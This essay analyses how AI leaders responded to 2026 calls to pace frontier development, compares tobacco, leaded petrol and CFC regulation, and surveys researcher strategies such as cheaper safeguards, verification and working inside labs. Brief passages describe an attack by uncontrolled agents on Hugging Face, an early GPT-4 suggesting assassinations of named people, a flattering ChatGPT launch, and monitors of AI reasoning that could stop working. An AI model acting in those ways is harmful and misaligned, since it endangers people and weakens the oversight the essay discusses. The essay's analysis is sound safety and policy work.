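Some of what Amodei asked for had happened by early December.

| Amodei's proposal in September | Progress by early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had introduced a weaker version |
| Common standards and a speed limit in democratic countries | The accord provided for audits and meetings but no speed limit |
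| Agreements with authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Companies acted most clearly on the proposal for embedded evaluators, which slows them down little. Altman had called it a "great idea" and promised to follow Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

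Model development did not visibly slow. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the second week of November, and by November 19 OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had Hydrogen and Neon. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators judged Anthropic to be moving twice as fast as before. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) ranked a METR report on how AI is speeding up AI research among the three biggest stories of that week. Amodei himself wrote in November that "now everything is happening faster".

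These releases are weaker evidence than they look, because companies had probably started work on the models before September. If a model takes six months to develop, a decision on September 12 to slow down wouldn't affect releases until the following March. We also don't know how fast the companies would have moved without the calls for restraint. But if they had cut back on capability research that autumn, they would have had a strong reason to announce it, since David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had publicly dared them to slow down without waiting for the government.

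Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had taken "first steps" towards following the laws he wants. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Twelve weeks after his first essay, the race continued, and the most that persuasion had clearly achieved was better monitoring of it.

### What changed the leaders' minds?

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of uncontrolled agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On this account, new evidence persuaded him after earlier arguments had failed to.

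OpenAI's experience fits this account. Its executives had reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff, but after the attack the company stopped some of its training for two weeks. Earlier arguments may still have helped, because people who had spent years thinking about loss of control could quickly explain why the attack mattered even though nobody was hurt. Without them, the attack might have looked like an ordinary security failure.

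Evidence doesn't easily explain why four rivals agreed within nine hours. Musk, Altman and Hassabis couldn't have learned much about AI safety from a 3,800-word essay. They did learn that a competitor was willing to call for a slowdown in public, which made it less risky for them to do the same. They also gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees, told Mills that AI companies are continually asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" If leaders had been having similar doubts, Amodei's essay may have influenced them more by making them feel free to agree than by informing them.

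Politics also influenced the announcements, which came about seven weeks before US congressional elections. Members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company that expects regulation would rather help write it, whether or not its leaders are worried about AI.

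A more sceptical explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market worth $30 trillion. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei's own wording gives this explanation some support, since he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

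The best reply is that a sincere leader afraid of being overtaken would propose the same thing. Protecting a lead also doesn't explain why Musk agreed, since his company was behind. He might have hoped that a slowdown would help him catch up, but then he and Amodei couldn't both have been right about who would benefit. The calls weren't free for the industry either. AI stocks fell that week, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". (It was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay didn't free it from investors.)

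Karpf's main objection is that the people who profit from AI shouldn't set its pace, and he thinks regulation should change their incentives instead. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. The events of that autumn support Karpf on this because, as far as outsiders could tell, even leaders who seemed worried didn't change their companies' pace.

Amodei describes another way to influence companies, through competition for staff. When someone turns down other offers because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story flatters Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice only to seem like a good fit for the company.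 He also objects that Anthropic can move its rivals towards better practices only by staying near the front of AI development, which pushes them to go faster too. Still, a company that ignores an argument for a safety practice may listen when it loses a good engineer for not having that practice.

### Persuading legislators

Company leaders say they need governments to act, so it would help to know how easily politicians change their minds. Researchers have measured this in experiments, though on subjects other than AI.

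In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. That is a large effect for a little information, but it changed the outcome in only about one municipality in ten, even though the letters are cheap and bring in money. Persuading a politician to limit a powerful industry would be much harder.

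Legislators also respond to what their voters think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal. They gave a random half of the 70 state representatives the results for their own districts, and those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The results contained no new information about whether the proposal was a good idea.

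Getting a meeting with leaders can be difficult. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local people who had donated to campaigns. When the request revealed that they were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. People who want to warn Congress about AI may therefore find it harder to get meetings than an industry that can donate far more.

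The closest thing to a test of this on AI is the work of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have supported the call anyway. Backing a campaign is also much easier than voting for a law that the government opposes.

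Voters can slow AI development without anyone persuading them about alignment. On November 3, 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. If enough places refuse to host data centres, AI companies will have less computing power, but this will limit careful and careless companies alike, and safety research too.

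## What research changed in tobacco, leaded petrol and CFCs

The calls to slow down AI are only a few months old, so nobody can judge their long-term effect yet. Tobacco, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thin the ozone layer, have much longer histories. In each case, researchers found that a profitable product did serious harm, the companies that made it resisted the finding, and use eventually fell, after a delay that ranged from four years to more than sixty.

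### Tobacco

Two large studies in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published theirs in the US a few months before Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published in Britain. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, the British team hadn't known about the American work.

Doll and Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who had other diseases. Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, but only 2 of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other patients. The odds of lung cancer were therefore about 14 times as high for smokers (647/2 divided by 622/27).

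Others had found signs of the link earlier, but the finding was hard to believe even before the industry attacked it. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes German studies from 1939 and 1943 that few English-speaking scientists cited until much later, partly because of the war. *Medicine and the Public* reports that Ernest Kennaway's research in Britain also pointed to cigarettes, but carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations, which many people didn't yet accept as an explanation.

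In 1954, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to amplify the sceptics. Internal documents later showed that the industry had known its products were addictive and caused cancer.

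The documents also suggest which remedies the companies feared, and an industry's opposition to a measure is decent evidence that the measure would reduce its sales. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large UK-based company, showing that the industry knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing didn't work. Companies promoted these agreements anyway, partly to prevent binding rules, but they opposed cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*.

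Smoking among British men fell slowly, from 80% in 1950 to less than 30% by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits Doll's early findings with a large influence on the decline. That seems right, since few people would quit to avoid a disease they didn't know smoking caused. But over those 55 years governments also restricted advertising, raised taxes and limited where people could smoke, so the findings can't account for the whole fall.

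Lawsuits took almost as long to have much effect. American smokers began suing in 1954, but for about forty years the companies paid them almost nothing, often arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. In the 1990s, state governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. That argument worked less well against the states because they hadn't chosen the risk, and leaked documents helped them prove what the companies had known. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

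The companies then raised prices by 45 cents a pack, or roughly a fifth. In rich countries, a 10% price rise usually cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this one should have cut it by about 8%. The settlement therefore worked partly as a tax, and smokers paid much of it. The industry is still profitable, and tobacco still causes more than 8 million deaths a year, according to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023).

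### Leaded petrol

Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to make engines run more smoothly. Workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon fell ill. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison the public too, but so gradually that it would be in "nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* describes this speech and the federal hearing that followed in May. Production paused briefly, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and sales resumed.

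Henderson was right, but he had no measurements of harm to the general public. For the next forty years, much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with leaded petrol, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But if exhaust fumes reach everyone, the people he used for comparison had been exposed too, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal that exposure.

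Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution while using lead to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from outside kept contaminating his samples, so he had to build an unusually clean laboratory. In 1965, he estimated that Americans had about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as was natural.

Even then, the industry had a large influence on official science. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned an assessment of lead in the air that it expected to be independent. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, several of the panel's members and advisers had ties to the oil and lead industries, so the agency decided not to rely on the 1972 report. The lead industry used the report in its publicity.

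By this time, carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded petrol. A 1970 law required them to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by about 90%, and most planned to use catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over metals such as platinum. Lead coats the metal and ruins the converter. The EPA therefore required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, and it would have needed to do so even if lead had been harmless to people.

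Health research sped up the decline in leaded petrol that converters had started. Converters did nothing about cars already on the road, and if drivers replace a twelfth of all cars each year, about 42% of the old ones are still in use ten years later. The EPA also used health evidence to limit the lead in those cars' fuel. That evidence grew stronger as lead use fell, because a national survey found that Americans' average blood lead dropped by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. In 1985, the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead still allowed in petrol by about 90% by the start of 1986. The US banned leaded petrol completely for road vehicles in 1996.

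### CFCs

CFCs were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this also made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

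The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other consumer brands followed, and the US banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed, so the makers of deodorant and polish could accept the theory at little cost, the equivalent of an alignment tax close to zero. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998).

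Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy alternative, and progress on those uses stopped. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how a scientific estimate of future ozone loss fell from 16% to between 2% and 4% in the early 1980s. Further research had made the danger look smaller than it was. The Reagan administration already disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

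In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. DuPont publicly supported limits on CFCs in 1986. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production over about a decade. They later tightened it to a complete phase-out, which rich countries had nearly finished by the end of 1995.

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. In a letter of March 4, 1988, quoted in Greenpeace's campaign paper *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Its promise resembled AI companies' promises to pause in that the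 company itself decided what counted as enough evidence.

### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests explain much of its support for regulating CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

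DuPont also needed the rule to be international. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont backed the treaty only once US officials could assure it that the terms wouldn't favour the Europeans. AI companies describe much the same problem when they say they can't slow down alone.

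People also disagree about how developed CFC substitutes were before the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that technology made the treaty possible, since DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, replies in Grist (2011) that the crucial advances all came after governments had agreed to the 50% cut. In 1979, DuPont had said that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. It repeated this to the EPA in 1986, having done no more research. Parson adds that DuPont and other US producers had endorsed only a mild limit and "screamed bloody murder" about the 50% cut.

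These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can know which molecule might work before it can make it cheaply and run a refrigerator on it. It can also hope to profit from a mild limit while opposing a strict one.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim that companies had secretly invented substitutes before the treaty. She counted patents that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals. The number of patents mentioning the substitutes was low and steady until 1987, then rose by about 400%, or 135% by a more cautious method. Companies hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, but the rise was gradual.

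This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough. It's weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because the rise becomes statistically clear only in 1989, after the 1988 findings had made stricter rules likely. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, which fits either explanation. In both, companies did most of the work because they expected to lose the right to sell CFCs.

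### How long it took, and why

| Product | Finding | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950, studies of lung cancer patients | Under 30% of British men smoked by 2005, down from 80% | 55 years |
| Leaded petrol, from Henderson's warning | 1925 | The US removed most of the remaining lead by 1986 | 61 years |
| Leaded petrol, from Patterson's estimate | 1965 | The same | 21 years |
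| CFCs in US spray cans | 1974, Molina and Rowland's theory | The US banned most of them in 1978 | 4 years |
| CFCs in all uses | 1974 | Rich countries had nearly stopped production by the end of 1995 | 21 years |

The end points aren't strictly comparable, since no government in the table banned cigarettes. The choice of starting point affects the comparison even more. Leaded petrol looks like the slowest case if we count from Henderson's warning, but no slower than CFCs if we count from Patterson's estimate. For most of the forty years between the two, the industry paid for much of the research on whether its own product was safe, so incentives delayed action partly by delaying knowledge of the harm.

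Research was clearly necessary for action on CFCs, because ozone is invisible and nobody would have guessed that spray cans were destroying it. Research was also necessary for action on tobacco, but no single team was essential, since two reached the same result in the same year. The case is weakest for leaded petrol, because catalytic converters would eventually have ended most use of lead in petrol even without research on its health effects.

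Change came fastest where a cheap substitute already existed. Where there was none, a binding rule was more useful than holding companies liable in court. The tobacco settlement came 48 years after the 1950 studies of smoking, while the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first paper linking CFCs to ozone loss. The protocol pushed companies to develop substitutes. According to Dugoua, it also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made it hard for those countries to take over the market.

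Even the ozone treaty has been slow to produce the result people wanted. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years, though it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000, according to the US agency NOAA (2026). The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066 (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025).

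One group of CFC substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and another turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner writes that industry and government officials largely ignored early warnings about both because they wanted replacements quickly. Wei Dai has a similar worry about AI, that solving the problem leaders can see may lead to the earlier release of a product with other problems they can't see.

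### What is different about AI

People remember these three cases because the researchers were right and something eventually changed, so we can't use them to estimate how often research succeeds. A fair sample would also include harms that nobody acted on and warnings that turned out to be false.

In most of these cases, governments also acted only after the harm was visible. Smokers and refinery workers had died, and the ozone hole had appeared. Losing control of a very capable AI might not leave time to act afterwards, although smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face may serve as warnings. The aerosol ban is encouraging because governments acted on a theory, before the harm was visible, but the ban also cost very little.

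AI leaders have more to fear from their product than these companies' leaders did, because they couldn't opt out of a catastrophe the way a tobacco executive could choose not to smoke. Personal exposure may have mattered in the ozone case. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty, and Dugoua notes that some people think his illness influenced him.

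On the other hand, CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to give them up. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, which puts them closer to the tobacco companies' position. They are also moving much faster. The aerosol ban came four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

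## What researchers can do when incentives are against them

The makers of spray cans gave up CFCs quickly because a cheap substitute already existed. Alignment researchers who expect little from companies' goodwill can likewise try to develop methods that even a selfish company would use. They can also do work that doesn't need a company's consent, or take a job at a company and argue for safety there.

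### Making the safe design cheaper

Lowering the alignment tax makes developers more likely to adopt a safety method and keep using it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that explains its reasoning in words people can read, and so may work more slowly than one that doesn't. The paper advises developers to improve the safe design's performance and to measure how much performance it loses on realistic tasks.

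Researchers probably can't make some safer designs competitive. An AI that picks at random from its best few plans is less likely to choose a harmful trick than one that always takes the top plan, but it is also worse at everything else, and Shah and colleagues don't expect it to be cost-effective. Readable reasoning was easier to adopt because writing out their reasoning made models both more capable and easier to monitor. That may not last if models do better still by reasoning in a form people can't follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to notice this change, by having another AI rate whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer.

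Anthropic's filters against weapons requests show how much researchers can reduce the computation a safeguard needs. An earlier version added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real requests, which limited its use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a more accurate filter that needed about 50% more computation. They then put a smaller filter in front of it, which checks everything and passes on only about a tenth. The smaller filter can tolerate false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. They also added a detector that needs very little computation and reuses calculations the main model has already made. The finished system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the more accurate filter and flagged 0.05% of requests.

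If the older filter adds 23% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds about 0.9%. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on running its models and expects a filter to save it $50 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. It would reject the old filter, which costs $230 million, and adopt the new one, which costs about $9 million. Anthropic was willing to use filters before they became this cheap, so the saving probably matters most at companies that care less about preventing misuse. These filters prevent misuse by customers, but the same calculation applies to methods that prevent misbehaviour by the AI.

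The alignment tax also includes engineers' time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) recommends a method partly because developers only have to add some artificial text to their existing training data. But models also lose ability in safety training, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that remedies have reduced this loss without eliminating it.

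The main objection is that a cheaper way to make AI obedient also helps people who want to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that researchers could in principle find ones that don't. For example, OpenAI had trained an early version of GPT-4 to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. A less careful developer than OpenAI could stop training at that point and release the model.

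### Work that companies won't fund

The GPT-4 example comes from *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which was written mainly for governments and foundations. Alignment work makes AI safer and more useful. Companies already pay to make AI more useful, so a public grant for the same work may only save them money. Guest and colleagues advise funders to look for projects that reduce a lot of risk relative to the usefulness they add.

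Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The first would reduce risk by 10 units, but a company would fund it anyway with 90% probability, so the grant adds 1 unit on average. The second would reduce risk by 4 units, but the chance of company funding is 10%, so the grant adds 3.6 units on average. Topics on which the leading companies had published almost nothing by 2024, such as how AI systems interact, are a reasonable place to look for projects like the second.

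Outside funding lets researchers find methods that a company wouldn't pay to develop, but the company may not use those methods either. Funders can partly avoid this problem by supporting work that other people can use without the company's help, such as tests of models already on sale.

Grants can also backfire, by speeding up AI more than they make it safer or by giving people a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues suggest asking outside experts to look for such effects before funding a project, and sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. But if a safer method is kept secret, the careless developers who most need it won't get it. Guest and colleagues still expected public funding of alignment to do much more good than harm.

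### Making hidden problems visible

Wei Dai's proposal addresses the "believed" link by showing leaders problems they have missed. This gives them another reason to delay a release, even if nobody has a solution, whereas solving a problem they already see may bring the release forward. Wei Dai would therefore judge this work mainly by how many leaders, officials and voters come to understand the problems, and thinks its main weakness so far is its limited reach beyond LessWrong. A popular book might help, and so might AI advisers that can explain difficult problems.

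Leaders will understand a problem more easily if someone can explain how it would lead to a catastrophe. One reader suggested ranking hidden problems by how plausible that explanation is, and recording how long people have spent looking for one. If many people have looked for years and found nothing, the problem is probably less important. This check is useful but biased against slow or philosophical problems. For example, an AI that permanently spread a mistaken idea of what is good might never cause a single event that anyone would call a catastrophe.

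Leaders may also see a problem and release the AI anyway. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Seeing the problem did affect what he said, but OpenAI paused only briefly, and only after a real attack. Researchers can't demonstrate most of the problems on Wei Dai's list as vividly.

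### Tools for checking on rivals

Leaders who believe a warning may still be afraid to slow down alone. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace for AI. Senior executives were among the employees who signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Building those tools is work for researchers, and it mainly repairs the "kept" link.

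A company may be willing to slow down if its rival does. If it gains 10 when both slow down and loses 30 when the rival secretly carries on, it should agree only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival will comply. At 60% confidence it would expect to lose 6, and at 90% it would expect to gain 6. A reliable way to check on the rival could raise the company's confidence from 60% to 90% without changing anyone's values.

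*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about states, which may refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. The methods it covers include accounting for how computing power was used, finding hidden back doors in hardware, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. These methods would have to be very robust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat undetected.

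Outsiders struggle with much simpler checks today. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), someone monitoring a model's written reasoning can get the full text from Anthropic but only summaries from OpenAI. Google shows the reasoning in its own console but doesn't pass it on to other companies' software.

Building tests and verification tools doesn't make anyone want to use them. Some laws now rely on evaluations, but the White House accord contains no speed limit that anyone could verify. A company can also use a test for a dangerous ability to improve that ability, as *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against working at AI companies, points out. The best reason to build the tools anyway is that good verification may take years to develop, and a government that decides to act after a disaster will have to use whatever already exists.

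### Taking a job at an AI company

Researchers who work inside a company could help get findings adopted, because they may be present when it decides whether to use them. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety research group Redwood imagines a careless company where only ten people take misalignment seriously. They can't make the company slow down, but they might get it to accept measures that require few resources and don't make anyone else's job harder. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, especially if researchers elsewhere prepared methods for them to use.

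Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who led the work on safety-performance trade-offs, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's job harder. He also guessed that the ten would get 0.3% of the company's computing, not the 3% that Shlegeris imagined. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, that would be $30 million instead of $300 million. But Shah thought they could still do useful work with it, such as checking afterwards what the company's own AI agents had done.

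OpenAI launched the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its tone team's doubts. The team was right, but working inside the company didn't give it enough influence to stop the launch.

The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* predicts that employees will come to share the company's aims. To change a company's direction, they would need to gain influence without being won over, push against the company's financial interests and survive the reaction. The essay also suggests that few could act as whistleblowers, because junior staff may never see the important evidence and anyone who speaks out will probably get only one chance.

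*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that colleagues can change people's views for bad reasons, and that high pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Even so, 80,000 Hours thinks some safety and security jobs at these companies are among the most useful anywhere. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person who gets the offer is probably better at it than the next candidate.

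Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic troubled Wei Dai, granted many of these worries in advance. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that companies are well placed to do some important things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could leave, and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI but would need its approval for anything specifically about his work there. He also admitted that his work on Claude's constitution might not address the main danger, which may come from AIs that ignore their instructions, however well written.

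The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is some evidence against the idea that AI companies co-opt everyone who works for them. So is a case described in 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, in which OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, leading to clarifications and commitments. However, Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter's signatories asked for preparations, not a slower pace now. Signing was also much easier than refusing to work on the next model.

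Which AI company a researcher works at may matter more than whether they work at one. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, but thinks one more person makes much less difference to which safety measures Anthropic adopts, because many people there would already push for them. The companies where an extra person could help most are probably also the ones where they would have the least support. Outsiders can do things that employees can't easily do, such as arguing publicly that a past release was dangerous. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* expects this advantage to matter more as the profits from unsafe releases grow.

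### Problems that research may not solve

All these strategies assume that the right research could help. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) rejects that assumption for problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers wanted. He lists eight, including misuse, the welfare of AIs and animals, gradual disempowerment and mistakes about ethics. Some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and Dickens doesn't expect much more in the ten years or less that may remain.

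Getting even one of the eight problems wrong could be catastrophic. If researchers had a 90% chance of solving each one in time, independently of the others, they would have only a 43% chance of solving all eight. With a 50% chance for each, their chance of solving them all would be about 1 in 250.

Dickens considers four alternatives: research into which approach to take, a pause in AI development, using human-level AI to solve the problems before anyone builds superintelligence, and steering superintelligence towards solving them. He prefers a pause, partly because companies are working on alignment but mostly ignore these other problems. But he notes that a pause may be unachievable, and that most people don't care about some of the problems and might not use the extra time to solve them.

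One commenter answered that if humans could solve these problems, human-level AIs could too. Dickens's essay already addresses part of this. Developers can easily check whether an AI has improved another AI, but not whether it has improved on Kant's philosophy, so AIs will probably get good at AI research first and may produce superintelligence before they have solved the philosophical problems. The commenter thought a very powerful AI would still be better at philosophy than people are now. That may be true, but its answers might come too late.

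Another commenter thought that a superintelligence with good values would solve the remaining problems. In that case the eight chances aren't independent, because that one success would lead to the others. But the kind of alignment most researchers work on would produce an AI that does what people want, and people may not want the right answer. Dickens points out that nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

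Nobody has tried alignment research on a large scale, so it is also too early to say that it has failed. A commenter observed that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars to work on these problems, and none has. The lack of such an effort weakens the comparison with the past 300 years, but also suggests that incentives are part of the reason progress has been slow.

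The most practical reply to the essay came from someone who researches inequality and the concentration of power. They agreed with most of the essay and also wanted a global pause, but they had no idea how to help bring one about, whereas their research at least suggested some useful things to do. Researchers with the right technical skills could also work on ways to verify that everyone had stopped, which a pause would need.

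## Changing the incentives through rules, liability, protest and the spread of power

Researchers can make some safety methods cheap, but others will stay expensive, and a company that looks only at its own finances won't use those. Governments, courts and protesters can change the company's finances. They can also try to change who decides about AI by giving a regulator power over AI companies, spreading AI among many more developers, or stopping its development until people know how to make it safe.

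### Amodei's plan for a law

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a US law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It would have five parts.

1. Risk assessments: a company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train the model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
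3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders with roughly the access of employees would work inside each company and check that its precautions operate as described.
4. A waiting period: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Capability thresholds: an agency could stop companies from training or deploying models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

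The plan covers models that only a company's own staff use, because these can also go wrong or be stolen, as Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Parekh thinks the plan's second and fifth parts together come close to requiring a licence to train models.

Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank supervision has a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had already found many of its problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators at an AI company would likewise need somebody willing to act on their findings.

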